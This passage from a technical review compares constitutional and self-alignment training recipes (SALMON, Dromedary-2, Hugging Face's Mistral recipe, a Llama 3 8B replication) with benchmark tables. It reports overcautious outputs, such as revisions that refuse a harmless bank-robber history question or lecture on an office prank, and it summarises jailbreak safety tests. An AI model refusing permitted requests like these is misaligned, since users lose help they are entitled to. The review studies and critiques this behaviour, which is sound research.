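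In a smaller demonstration, the researchers varied the principles and kept the generator fixed. Dromedary-2, before PPO, wrote 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picked the best one under different lists of principles. For a request to find a hacking forum on the dark web, all three winning answers decline. The one chosen under helpfulness principles adds legitimate sites for learning about security, the one under harmlessness principles is a short refusal, and the one under honesty principles explains that the assistant cannot search the dark web. The examples are hand-picked. In this one, the principles changed how the assistant refused, but the generator could already refuse.

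### Dromedary-2 against Llama-2-Chat

The natural comparison is Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model using 27,540 human demonstrations and about 1.4 million human preferences. Sun and colleagues used two chatbot tests, both graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and measures how often a model's answer beats one from OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003. The table includes Vicuna for reference.

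| Model | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 | not reported |
| Dromedary-2 after PPO | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 88.32% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 | 92.66% |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.13 | 7.46 | 6.79 | 88.99% |

SELF-ALIGN alone raised Llama 2 to the level of Meta's chat model on MT-Bench. PPO added another 0.46 points and helped more in the second turn than in the first. But Llama-2-Chat leads Dromedary-2 by more than four points on AlpacaEval, so the claim that Dromedary-2 surpasses it depends on the test. SALMON leaves human evaluation for future work.

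Some of Dromedary-2's other leads over Llama-2-Chat come from preserving the base model's abilities. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, raw Llama 2 scored 63.5, Dromedary-2 64.3 and Llama-2-Chat 27.9. Meta's training apparently damaged an ability that SALMON preserved. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Dromedary-2 scored 66.3 when it reasoned step by step, against 57.7 for the base model and 52.2 for Llama-2-Chat. When the models answered directly, Dromedary-2 scored slightly below the base model, at 51.4 against 53.1. PPO therefore seems to have helped the model write out its reasoning more than it helped it answer directly.

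The published samples show one useful effect of PPO. When asked to speak as Elon Musk and explain why people should go to Mars, the model replied before PPO that it could not fully emulate a real person, but after PPO it answered in character. The SELF-ALIGN rules already allowed celebrity parodies, so the earlier refusal was another case of the student not learning a rule that was in the prompt.

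### How much Llama 2 could already do

The HHH Eval shows the starting point most clearly. For this test, Sun and colleagues skipped SELF-ALIGN and applied SALMON directly to raw Llama 2 70B for 20 to 50 PPO steps, with separate lists of principles for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The table compares their results with the earlier figures for LLaMA-65B and the first Dromedary after its third stage.

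| Category | LLaMA-65B | First Dromedary | Llama 2 70B | SALMON, helpful | SALMON, harmless | SALMON, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

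On this test, replacing the base model raised the score as much as SELF-ALIGN had. Llama 2 scored 0.86 before any alignment training, slightly more than the first Dromedary scored after SELF-ALIGN. The two models scored the same on harmlessness, the category where SELF-ALIGN had made nearly all of its difference.

SALMON then moved the overall score to between 0.84 and 0.88. The best of the three runs gained about four answers, and the other two lost about four each. As intended, harmlessness principles tended to raise harmlessness and lower helpfulness, and helpfulness principles tended to do the opposite. But with about 50 pairs per category, most of these shifts amount to one or two answers. The largest change was an unwanted drop from 0.88 to 0.77 in the "other" category for two of the runs.

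The HHH Eval measures only whether a model recognizes the better answer, so these numbers do not show that SALMON is useless. The base model's score of 0.86 also leaves little room for improvement. That score may be high because Llama 2's later training text contained more assistant conversations than LLaMA's, or even some of the test, which was already public. Anyone repeating the recipe on a new base model should run the HHH Eval before training. If the model already scores near 0.9, a similar score after training is almost no evidence about the effect of the principles. The paper reports no HHH Eval score for the finished Dromedary-2.

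The starting model mattered on MT-Bench too. SALMON raised the SELF-ALIGN version of Llama 2 from 6.91 to 7.37, but it raised Llama-2-Chat only from 6.88 to 6.95, and Llama-2-Chat's second-turn score did not change. Llama-2-Chat had already been through several rounds of RLHF, so there may have been little left for SALMON to improve. The reward model was also trained on pairs of answers written by the SELF-ALIGN model, so its scores may be less reliable on answers in Llama-2-Chat's style.

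The two runs also differed in their principles and training length. Llama-2-Chat trained for 100 steps on nine helpfulness principles, with the safety principles removed, while Dromedary-2 used the list of 14 and usually did best between 100 and 200 steps. The gap in gains is therefore only a hint about the effect of the starting model. The Llama-2-Chat run was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but Sun and colleagues reported only its MT-Bench scores, which do not show whether it did.

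### The human preferences in the reward model

The SALMON paper's comparison of human supervision lists Dromedary-2 with six demonstrations and zero preference annotations. But half of the 320,000 pairs used to pre-train the reward model are human preferences that Anthropic had collected about helpfulness and harmlessness. The other half come from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). The paper calls these synthetic, but they derive from the votes of Reddit users.

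Sun and colleagues disclose both datasets in their description of the training data. They say they followed Llama-2-Chat in using existing public preferences, to help the reward model generalize and to prevent reward hacking. The zero is defensible as a count of new annotations collected for the project, but it leaves out at least 160,000 existing human judgments that shaped the assistant. These judgments are outside supervision, and they enter through the reward model, which is used to score the assistant's answers.

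The accuracy table suggests that most of the reward model's ability to recognize harm came from these human preferences. On Anthropic's harmlessness test, the reward model agreed with the human choice 70.3% of the time after pre-training alone. The full SALMON training, with harmlessness principles provided, raised this to 71.2%. The fine-tuned Dromedary-2 scored 54.3% when asked which answer was more harmless, barely better than chance. That labeler alone seems unlikely to have produced a reward model with 71% accuracy.

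The comparison favors the reward model because the test and half of the pre-training pairs come from the same Anthropic dataset, so it had been trained on similar prompts and the same annotators' judgments. The labeler had no such training, and some of its disagreements with the crowdworkers may have been reasonable. It also answered a bare question without the detailed principles. On helpfulness, the gap was much smaller (71.8% against 68.4%) even though the reward model had the same advantage, so unfamiliarity with the dataset probably can't explain the whole gap on harmlessness.

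Raw Llama 2 chose the harmless answer in 91% of the HHH Eval pairs, but its fine-tuned version could barely judge Anthropic's pairs. Pairs in the HHH Eval tend to have a clear right answer, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two answers from similar models, which might both be somewhat harmful. A labeler in SALMON faces a choice like the crowdworkers', since both answers come from one model. A high HHH Eval score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do the labeling.

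The principles still had a large effect on how the reward model applied what it had learned. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness principles raised its harmlessness accuracy by seven points and lowered its helpfulness accuracy by thirteen. No one has repeated the PPO run with a reward model trained on the synthetic labels alone. Until someone does, the gain from 6.91 to 7.37 can only be attributed to the principles, the labeler, the length bonus and the human preferences together.

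### What changed between the two Dromedaries

The two Dromedaries are built on different generations of LLaMA, and nearly every other part of the recipe changed as well.

| Part | Dromedary | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B |
| Prompts for writing answers | About 367,000, written by LLaMA | About 150,000, from public collections |
| Rules in the prompt | 16 | 17 |
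| Worked examples | 5 | 6 |
| Extra stage for longer answers | Yes | No |
| Reward model and PPO | No | Yes |
| Human preference data | None | At least 160,000 pairs, in the reward model |

Dromedary-2 took its prompts from existing datasets instead of having a base model generate them. Of these, 90,000 came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Another 20,000 came from two sets of prompts, one written by volunteers and the other by Databricks employees, and the remaining 40,000 came from OpenOrca, which draws on existing collections of language tasks. The pipeline kept only each user's first message and discarded the answers. Real questions still give the generator evidence of what people want from an assistant, which it would lack if a base model made up the questions.

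The new rule is that the assistant should reply in the user's language. The new worked example, a list of ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday party, comes from the Vicuna project's code. It is far longer than most of the original examples and gives an overview followed by details and a summary.

TruthfulQA allows a partial comparison. LLaMA-65B gave answers that were both truthful and informative 53% of the time, and Llama 2 70B did so 50% of the time, so the newer base model had no initial advantage. The final version of the first Dromedary reached 61%. Dromedary-2 reached 75% before PPO and 84% after it. The increase from 61% to 75% did not involve a reward model, so it must come from the new prompts and examples, Llama 2 making better use of the rules, or both. Meta reported the Llama 2 figure and may have used a slightly different automatic grader, but that is unlikely to explain the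 14-point difference between the two Dromedaries.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary-2 still invents facts and makes reasoning errors. They suspect the cause is the reward model, which started from a fine-tuned model with the same gaps in its knowledge. A principle that favors accurate answers doesn't give such a reward model the facts it needs to identify them.

### Later reward models that read principles

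Others had trouble building on SALMON directly. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted that Dromedary-2 was public but the reward model's weights and synthetic training data were not. They trained their own reward model on a single base model, Qwen3-8B. It reads a principle and several answers, reasons in writing, and scores and ranks the answers.

On RABench, a test of 50 principles that the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 71.3% for plain Qwen3-8B to 81.9% after training. The training labels came from a vote among four strong outside models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method is far from self-alignment. The same four models drafted the benchmark's answers, which people then checked, so part of the gain is closer agreement with those models.

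Yu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train a version that they describe as resembling SALMON. It scored 62.3%, worse than no training. The resemblance is loose, since SALMON's reward model learned from comparisons between answers and returned a number. Their tests on pairs of a short correct answer and a long wrong one are more useful for anyone writing principles. Listing goals such as accuracy and detail without ranking them could work worse than vaguely asking for good responses, but stating which goal comes first helped a great deal. SALMON gives its reward model three randomly chosen principles with no ranking, so adding one would be easy.

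DeepSeek's version has the reward model write its own principles for each question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment that came close to testing one set of principles on two models. GPT-4o wrote principles, and the researchers kept those that had led it to the correct verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, these principles raised Gemma-2-27B's score from 59.1% to 68.0%, but GPT-4o's only from 76.1% to 77.8%. On a second test, of instruction following, both models gained a little over one point.

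The weaker judge gained much more than the stronger one from the same text on one test, where it had more room to improve, and no more on the other. The filtering used the correct answers, which inflates the gains for both models, but the experiment still shows that a principle's effect can depend heavily on the model reading it. Liu and colleagues used Gemma-2-27B for their main reward model. They also trained larger models the same way, mainly to compare a bigger judge with a smaller one that votes over several attempts.

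In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built principle-reading reward models on two base models. They extracted more than 1,000 distinct principles from written feedback by over 7,000 people, then trained a model to answer whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They call their fast version the first reward model of its type to accept principles from the user, although SALMON's reward model did so two years earlier.

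On their own test of principle-following, the Llama 3.3 70B version scored 91.6% and the Qwen3-32B version scored 83.8%. The Llama version answers immediately while the Qwen version reasons first, so the gap can't be attributed to the base model. An ordinary reward model trained on similar data, without access to the principles, scored 89.5% on the same test, so most of the pairs evidently contain one answer that is better by almost any standard. A convincing test of principle-following needs pairs in which the right choice changes with the principle, as in SALMON's negated examples.

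None of these projects trained the same principle-reading reward model on two base models with everything else fixed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on ordinary reward models, which aren't given principles. They trained one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and another from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. They then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

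The reward model built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the one built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The two pretrained models showed the same split before any assistant training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of the training run and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others even after 100,000 pairs.

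The test covers only small models and one-word answers, which matter little when choosing an assistant, but its results affect how SALMON's human data should be understood. Pre-training on 320,000 pairs may have diluted Llama 2's own leanings as well as taught the reward model about harm. A team that drops those pairs to make the method fully self-aligned could end up with a reward model that depends more on its base model. A written principle might correct for such a leaning, as the rule against self-praise corrected for the labeler's. Christian and colleagues did not test this, but a simple test would be to add a principle to the reward model's input and check whether the Llama and Gemma rankings become more similar.

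## Generating critiques and revisions with a chat model: the Hugging Face recipe

Neither version of Dromedary used critique and revision, the first stage of Anthropic's original method. In February 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, applied it to a small open model and published the full recipe in a blog post, *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*. The generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, is a chat model from the French company Mistral AI. It answers harmful requests, critiques its own answers and rewrites them. The student is Mistral 7B, the base model from which Mistral AI made the generator.

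The first Dromedary generated its training data with the base LLaMA model, using five examples to show what an assistant's answer looks like. The Hugging Face recipe used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already trained for chat, so some of what the final model learned came from Mistral-7B-Instruct's own training data.

### One request through the pipeline

The prompts come from a public Anthropic dataset in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model and then compared its replies. Hugging Face took the roughly 42,600 opening prompts and did not use the human comparisons. The prompts vary a lot in seriousness, and one just asks for some English cuss words.

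Another prompt asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. Mistral-7B-Instruct replies with a numbered plan that starts with choosing a target phone, so that the thief can blend in with other customers. The pipeline then adds a critique instruction from the constitution, which asks whether the request drew out anything illegal or dangerous and what the model should have answered. After the critique, the pipeline tells the model to rewrite its answer without the offending content. The revision begins with a reminder that theft is unethical and illegal.

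In SFT, the student learns to produce the revision in response to the original request. In DPO, the revision is the preferred answer and the theft plan is the rejected one. Hugging Face split the prompts evenly between the two stages, with about 21,300 for each.

The Hugging Face recipe has no labeler and assumes that the revision is always better than the original answer. In Constitutional AI, the fine-tuned student wrote two new answers and another model chose between them under a principle. Moodley and Kapros, in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, call the assumption "a handy cheat", since it avoids generating a second dataset. However, a failed revision still enters DPO as the preferred answer.

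Both answers in each pair also come from the generator, which creates the mismatch that Rafailov and colleagues warned about for DPO. The SFT stage should reduce it, because the student first learns to write like the generator's revisions, but the student will also pick up their oddities. For example, the iPhone revision sounds more like a comment on somebody's question than a reply to the person who asked it, and both training stages reinforce that style.

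### Fitting the prompts to Mistral

Hugging Face wanted a generator that follows instructions but has little safety training, because if the model refused at once, both responses in the preference pair would be refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct suited this purpose. Its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, describes it as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms.

The generator could recognize harm well, however. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) gave it a four-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to be careful and avoid harmful content. With that prompt, it declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. They also had it classify prompts and answers as acceptable or not. Of the items it accepted, 99.4% were acceptable, and it accepted 95.6% of all the acceptable ones. The test sets were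 the developers' own, but the results suggest that the generator mostly needed instructions to use an ability it already had.

Hugging Face used Anthropic's principles unchanged with Mistral, but changed the prompts around them. Mistral's revisions could start with a phrase such as "sure, here is a revised response". A student model trained on these would start its replies to users the same way, even though the users had never seen a first draft. Hugging Face reduced the problem by adding worked examples to Mistral's prompt. It made new examples instead of using the ones Anthropic had published because it judged the underlying models too different.

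One of the new examples starts with a request for ideas to prank a boss. The first answer lists ten pranks, most of which involve impersonation, and one has colleagues send money to a fake account. The critique explains the possible harm. The revision then begins its reply without announcing it, as the example was meant to demonstrate. But it offers no pranks, only a warning about confusion, mistrust and damaged relationships. The instruction was to remove harmful content, and a harmless office joke would have met it. As in Dromedary, a worked example can carry guidance that the written rules do not contain, in this case to respond to a mildly mischievous request with a lecture.

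Hugging Face found that small models in particular need a good system prompt, worked examples or post-processing of their answers. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), a later replication with Llama 3 8B, also found repetitive output.

Conversation formatting errors can cause trouble in this pipeline. NVIDIA built a version for NeMo, its toolkit for training models, using the same Mistral generator. In the code discussion for that version, NVIDIA's engineers report that their converted copy of Mistral's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, mishandled the marker that opens a conversation, so they switched to the original tokenizer. It helps to check the formatting early when changing generators, because a chat model that receives badly formatted conversations may write poor critiques, and the problem could easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

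### Critiques that miss the harm

Hugging Face shows that a critique can overlook a clear violation but gives no figure for how often this happened. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a course project that repeated the recipe with the later Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shows one way it can happen. The request is again about stealing an iPhone, and the model again supplies a plan, this time surrounded by disclaimers. The pipeline then happens to draw a principle about misogyny, which doesn't cover theft.

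The critique addresses gender bias and describes the only hint of it, the plan's use of the word "distraction", as far-fetched. The revision then repeats the theft plan. Mistral followed the instruction, so a stronger generator might have failed in the same way. The problem was the random choice of principle. Anthropic used four rounds, so a later principle could catch what an earlier one had missed. Hugging Face's recipe has only one round, so if the chosen principle is irrelevant, the plan stays in the training data as an example of a good answer.

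The project tried to fix this by having the model tag each answer with up to three problems, such as "illegal" or "sexist", and then favoring principles that cover those tags. The model found no problems in roughly 60% of the answers. One version of the training data left these answers out, and another kept them with randomly drawn principles.

Matching the principles brought no clear benefit. After SFT and DPO, the version that dropped the untagged answers avoided harm on only 4 of 10 prompts under a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. The version that kept them and the one that used plain random selection both avoided harm on all 10. The project started with only 3,000 prompts for each training stage, so losing more than half of them may have mattered more than the better matching. The 60% figure is still useful, because a generator that already refuses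 some harmful requests, as version 0.3 did, can turn a large set of red-team prompts into a much smaller set of real corrections.

### Did the revisions improve helpfulness?

For the SFT stage, Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B on all of UltraChat, a set of ordinary helpful conversations, and added different shares of the constitutional data. Training on the constitutional data alone might teach the model to treat every request as harmful. The MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 with UltraChat alone to about 6.38 with 15% of the constitutional data, and it kept rising as the share grew.

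The post says that this 15% is about 32,000 examples, which cannot be right, since the whole SFT half has only 21,300. The code in Hugging Face's *alignment handbook*, the collection of training recipes that includes this one, uses a fraction of 0.15 to select 15% of a dataset's training portion, which would be about 3,200 examples here. The post is therefore probably off by a factor of ten. Combined with roughly 200,000 UltraChat conversations, 3,200 revisions would make up less than 2% of the training data.

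Hugging Face suspects that the gain came from the generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It is a fairly strong chat model, and a student trained on its revisions may gain some of its helpfulness along with its refusals. Jiang and colleagues measured the generator's MT-Bench score at 6.84, well above the student's starting score, which supports this explanation.

A rise of 0.13 is too small to need much explanation. When Jiang and colleagues ran the test ten times on the same model, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.1. Changes in training can make a larger difference. In *Zephyr*, an earlier project by much of the same team, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) also trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat alone, and their model scored 6.64. That is 0.39 higher than the baseline in the constitutional recipe, a difference three times the reported gain.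 The steady rise with more data is better evidence than the first increase. In March 2024, however, a user complained on Hugging Face's *Issues* page that the constitutional models did not reach the published MT-Bench scores.

If the student inherits helpfulness from the generator, the gain should vanish when they are the same model. *Contextual Constitutional AI* used one model for both, and the model's score fell from 6.62 to 5.58 after SFT, then recovered to 6.01 after DPO. This result fits the inheritance explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. The project mixed 3,000 revisions with only 800 UltraChat conversations, so the student may have had too little ordinary helpful data to keep its skills.

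### Ten harmful requests

To test safety, Hugging Face took ten prompts from the held-out part of the dataset and read the answers. The prompts included requests about tarnishing someone's reputation, stealing a neighbor's pet and tracking a spouse. The team repeated the test with a short safety instruction before each prompt, with a common role-playing jailbreak, and with both. The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided undesirable content. It also includes results for a second, sarcastic version of the constitution.

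| Model | Request alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Sarcastic, SFT only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Sarcastic, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Ten prompts support only a rough comparison, but the gap between the constitutional models and the baseline is wide in every column. One of the ten, which asks for pranks to play on a nerd at school, is a weaker test because the generator's prompt had contained the worked example about pranking a boss.

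The baseline is also weak. It was presumably trained on the same helpful data without the constitutional part, and that data was not designed to teach refusals. Tunstall and colleagues say that they did not consider safety in Zephyr. They had even filtered UltraChat for helpfulness, because an early model answered questions such as how to clean a car by first saying that it had no personal experiences. The comparison therefore shows that training on revised answers to harmful requests makes a model refuse more of them, but not how much the constitution contributed.

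Hugging Face did not run a more informative control, which would leave out the constitution. In that control, Mistral-7B-Instruct would answer the same 21,300 prompts under the four-sentence system prompt that had made it decline every unsafe request, and the student would train on those answers. If that student also scored 10 out of 10, the critiques and principles would have added nothing that this test can detect.

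The safety instruction did not help the baseline, whose count went from 5 to 4. For the request about ruining a reputation, it added some cautious words but left the harmful advice in place. Mistral's developers got much better results with their system prompt, but they used it on a different model. Hugging Face's instruction is also missing a few words as published, which may have made it less effective.

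DPO made no difference to the constitutional model's counts, even under the jailbreak, where there was room to improve. This may be because the constitutional pairs were a small minority of the DPO training data. According to Hugging Face's model card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, DPO used them together with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with ranked answers. The card's step counts imply about 66,000 pairs per pass through the data, fewer than the two datasets contain together, so this explanation assumes the run kept all of UltraFeedback.

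The card also shows heavy overfitting. A model that has learned nothing has a DPO loss of 0.69. The loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, about 0.50, just after the first pass and rose to 0.63 by the end of the third, while the loss on training pairs fell to around 0.03. By the end, even the preferred held-out answers were much less likely than at the start. The rejected ones had become less likely still, and the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two.

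This overfitting may not have hurt the model's answers. Zephyr overfitted similarly, and Tunstall and colleagues got their best chat scores from three passes of DPO. Someone repeating the recipe should save a copy of the model after each pass and compare the copies' answers, since the loss doesn't reliably indicate which copy is best.

### The same generator with a sarcastic constitution

Hugging Face also kept Mistral and rewrote the revision instructions for two of Anthropic's principles to imitate Grok, xAI's assistant. Under one principle, the model is now instructed to write a revision that sarcastically calls out insensitivity, sexism or racism. Under the other, it is instructed to humorously refuse to help with crime. The critique instructions stayed the same. Most questions about dependence on the base model require testing different models with the same principles.

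The student model and the helpful data also stayed the same. Hugging Face's model card, *Mistral 7B Grok*, lists the same base model, and TensorBlock's converted copy, *HuggingFaceH4/mistral-7b-grok*, lists UltraChat alongside the new sarcastic dataset.

The style changed completely. Asked how to embezzle money, the generator now wrote "Whoa, there, partner!" and warned of a joyride to "Embezzlementville". On the ten harmful requests without a jailbreak, the sarcastic student refused about as often as the polite one. So the new text changed the wording of refusals far more than their frequency, much as SALMON's reward model selected differently worded refusals under different principles. With the jailbreak, the sarcastic versions did better, perhaps because a model told to play a role can keep up mockery more easily than formal refusals, though with only ten prompts the difference could also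 be luck.

The constitution did not fully determine the style of the revisions. Hugging Face noticed that many of them sounded like a Texas cowboy, although the two published principles ask only for sarcasm and humor. The published worked example, which opens with "Oh honey" and ridicules a complaint about people on welfare, doesn't sound like a cowboy either. The accent seems to come from the way Mistral writes humorous refusals, and another generator with the same constitution might have produced a different character.

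Sarcasm also introduced new kinds of failure. In one example, the user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The revision insults the would-be thief's intelligence in the tone the principle calls for, but then breaks the principle by recommending the night because fewer people are around. It ends by suggesting earning money legally. Another prompt consists only of "Hispanic Word of the Day", and the revision replies with a taunt about not knowing what it means to be Hispanic, which is closer to the insensitivity the model was supposed to call out.

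The experiment changed the principles and the worked examples together, so we can't tell which produced the sarcasm. After DPO, the student used both the sarcastic and the ordinary style. Hugging Face thinks this happened because the DPO data included UltraFeedback, which has ordinary answers. The team still found the DPO version too snarky and recommended the SFT version.

### The data that Mistral did not write

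Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the student's base model, generated the answers, critiques and revisions. The recipe is self-alignment only in the limited sense that both models belong to one family. But Jiang and colleagues had already trained the generator to be an assistant on public instruction datasets, which they do not name. Public datasets of that period often contained ChatGPT's answers, so some of the generator's behavior may have come from ChatGPT.

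The helpful data came from other models. Tunstall and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, generated UltraChat's conversations. UltraFeedback's answers came from a range of models, and GPT-4 rated them for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore wrote most of the student's SFT examples, and GPT-4's ratings strongly influenced its preference training. Of the training data, the refusals can most fairly be credited to Mistral and the constitution.

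NVIDIA's NeMo tutorial follows the original method more closely. It uses the same generator and student, but the fine-tuned student writes the answers for the preference pairs, and a separate labeler judges them against a principle.

| Part | Constitutional AI (2022) | Hugging Face | NVIDIA NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Helpful model trained with RLHF | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |
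| Student | Normally a base model | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B base |
| Writer of the harmlessness pairs | Fine-tuned student | Generator | Fine-tuned student |
| Labeler | Normally a base model | None | Mixtral-8x7B |
| Helpful data for SFT | Helpful model's answers | UltraChat | NVIDIA's instruction mix |
| Helpful preferences | Human comparisons | UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4 | Anthropic's human comparisons |
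| Preference training | Reward model and RL | DPO | Reward model and PPO |

The NeMo labeler, Mixtral-8x7B, is a much larger model from Mistral AI. It can prefer either answer, so a bad answer does not win automatically, as it can in Hugging Face's pairs. The human comparisons add outside supervision about helpfulness, as they did at Anthropic. Running both recipes on the same prompts could show whether the labeler is worth the extra work, but the tutorial reports no scores. It ends by asking the finished model how to hack a neighbor's wifi and does not print the reply.

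Hugging Face's finished dataset has been easier to reuse than its generation step. Moodley and Kapros fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a chat model about a quarter of Mistral's size, on small samples of the dataset. This avoids generating critiques on a single graphics card, but SmolLM2 then learns from corrections of Mistral's mistakes, some of which it might never make, and its own typical mistakes may go uncorrected.

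## Cleaning the revisions of a small model: Llama 3 8B

Xue Zhang of Stanford University ran critique and revision on Llama 3 8B, a Meta base model about the same size as Mistral 7B, and published the results in *Constitution or Collapse?* in April 2025. The finished assistant complied with fewer harmful requests, but it sometimes ended an answer by repeating its closing pleasantries over and over.

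Zhang concluded that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning it appears only in models that are large enough. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites a Llama 3 8B run as evidence that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse. But Zhang trained no larger model, and the loop could have several other causes.

### A history question that lost its answer

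Zhang first fine-tuned the base model on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, so that it could hold a conversation. Zhang then used this model to generate, critique and revise answers to Anthropic's public set of harmful prompts, which produced about 11,000 conversations, 10,000 of them for training. After SFT on the revisions, the student wrote two new answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. Zhang then trained the student with DPO on about 5,000 of the resulting 6,000 pairs.

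In the paper's example, a user asks which bank robbers were best at getting away with it. The first answer is a list that starts with John Dillinger. According to the critique, nothing in the answer is offensive, and the only problem is the question's admiring tone. The revision still replaces the list with a statement about how serious crime is. In the second stage, one of the student's two answers declines because the question would take too much research, and the other warns that bank robbery has severe consequences. GPT-4o preferred the one that declined. These examples train the model to refuse a harmless history question, so the data would probably have reduced helpfulness somewhat even without the loops.

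The table compares the final model with Llama 3 8B after the GPT-4 instruction data alone. HeX-PHI is a set of harmful requests. (The paper's abstract attributes the attack success rate to MT-Bench by mistake.)

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, HeX-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

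About four fifths of the MT-Bench loss is in the second turn, when the model can see its own first answer. If that answer ended in a loop, the second could repeat it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a model grows more confident in continuing a repetition the longer it goes on. The training data could also explain the loss. The examples were single exchanges about harmful topics, and Zhang mentions no ordinary helpful conversations among them. A student trained that way might get worse at follow-up questions even if it never looped.

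### From emojis to repeated sentences

In the published sample, the model offers further help, writes "Have a great day! :)", and then repeats the offer in slightly different words. Zhang checked the training data and found repeated emojis in many of the revisions.

SFT trains a model to predict each next token, and inside a row of identical emojis the right prediction is always the previous token. If such rows tend to end friendly replies, the model learns to copy at the point where it should stop. Once it has copied one closing sentence, its context contains two copies, which makes a third more likely.

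Zhang did not test whether a model that copies emojis would also copy whole sentences, and this is the weak step in the argument. In a 2026 follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang also blames boilerplate endings in the revisions. That makes the step more plausible, because the student would already have seen the sentences it repeats.

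Other work supports the idea that models trained on repetitive data produce repetitive output. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different instruction sets and measured the share of two-word sequences that repeated earlier ones. This share was 5.5% in one training set and 15.1% in the resulting output, compared with 10.3% and 54.1% for a set built from Wikipedia text. The two sets differ in much more than repetition, but Li and colleagues also found that randomly hiding repeated phrases from the attention of GPT-2, a smaller model, during training made its output much less repetitive with the data unchanged.

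DPO could also have caused the loop. Meta's report on this model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes "tail repetition" when the DPO loss includes the tokens that end a message. The preferred and rejected answers both contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this conflict damaged the model's ability to stop. Meta left the tokens out of the loss. Zhang does not mention doing so, and the loops Zhang reports come from the model after DPO. Sampling a few hundred answers from the student before DPO would help separate the two explanations, because if the student already loops, the DPO loss can't have started it.

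### Measuring repetition before training

Zhang's 2025 paper does not count how many revisions contained repeated emojis or how many final answers looped. The follow-up defines three measures that need no judge model and run in seconds. All three use n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words.

The repeated n-gram rate is the share of n-grams that are not new:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}$$

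Distinct-n is the number of unique n-grams divided by the total. For a single answer, it equals one minus rep-n. Pooling all the answers before counting makes it more useful, because it then also falls when thousands of answers share a closing line, even if each answer uses that line only once.

The tail-loop rate is the share of answers whose last sentence, or last four words, already appeared earlier in the same answer.

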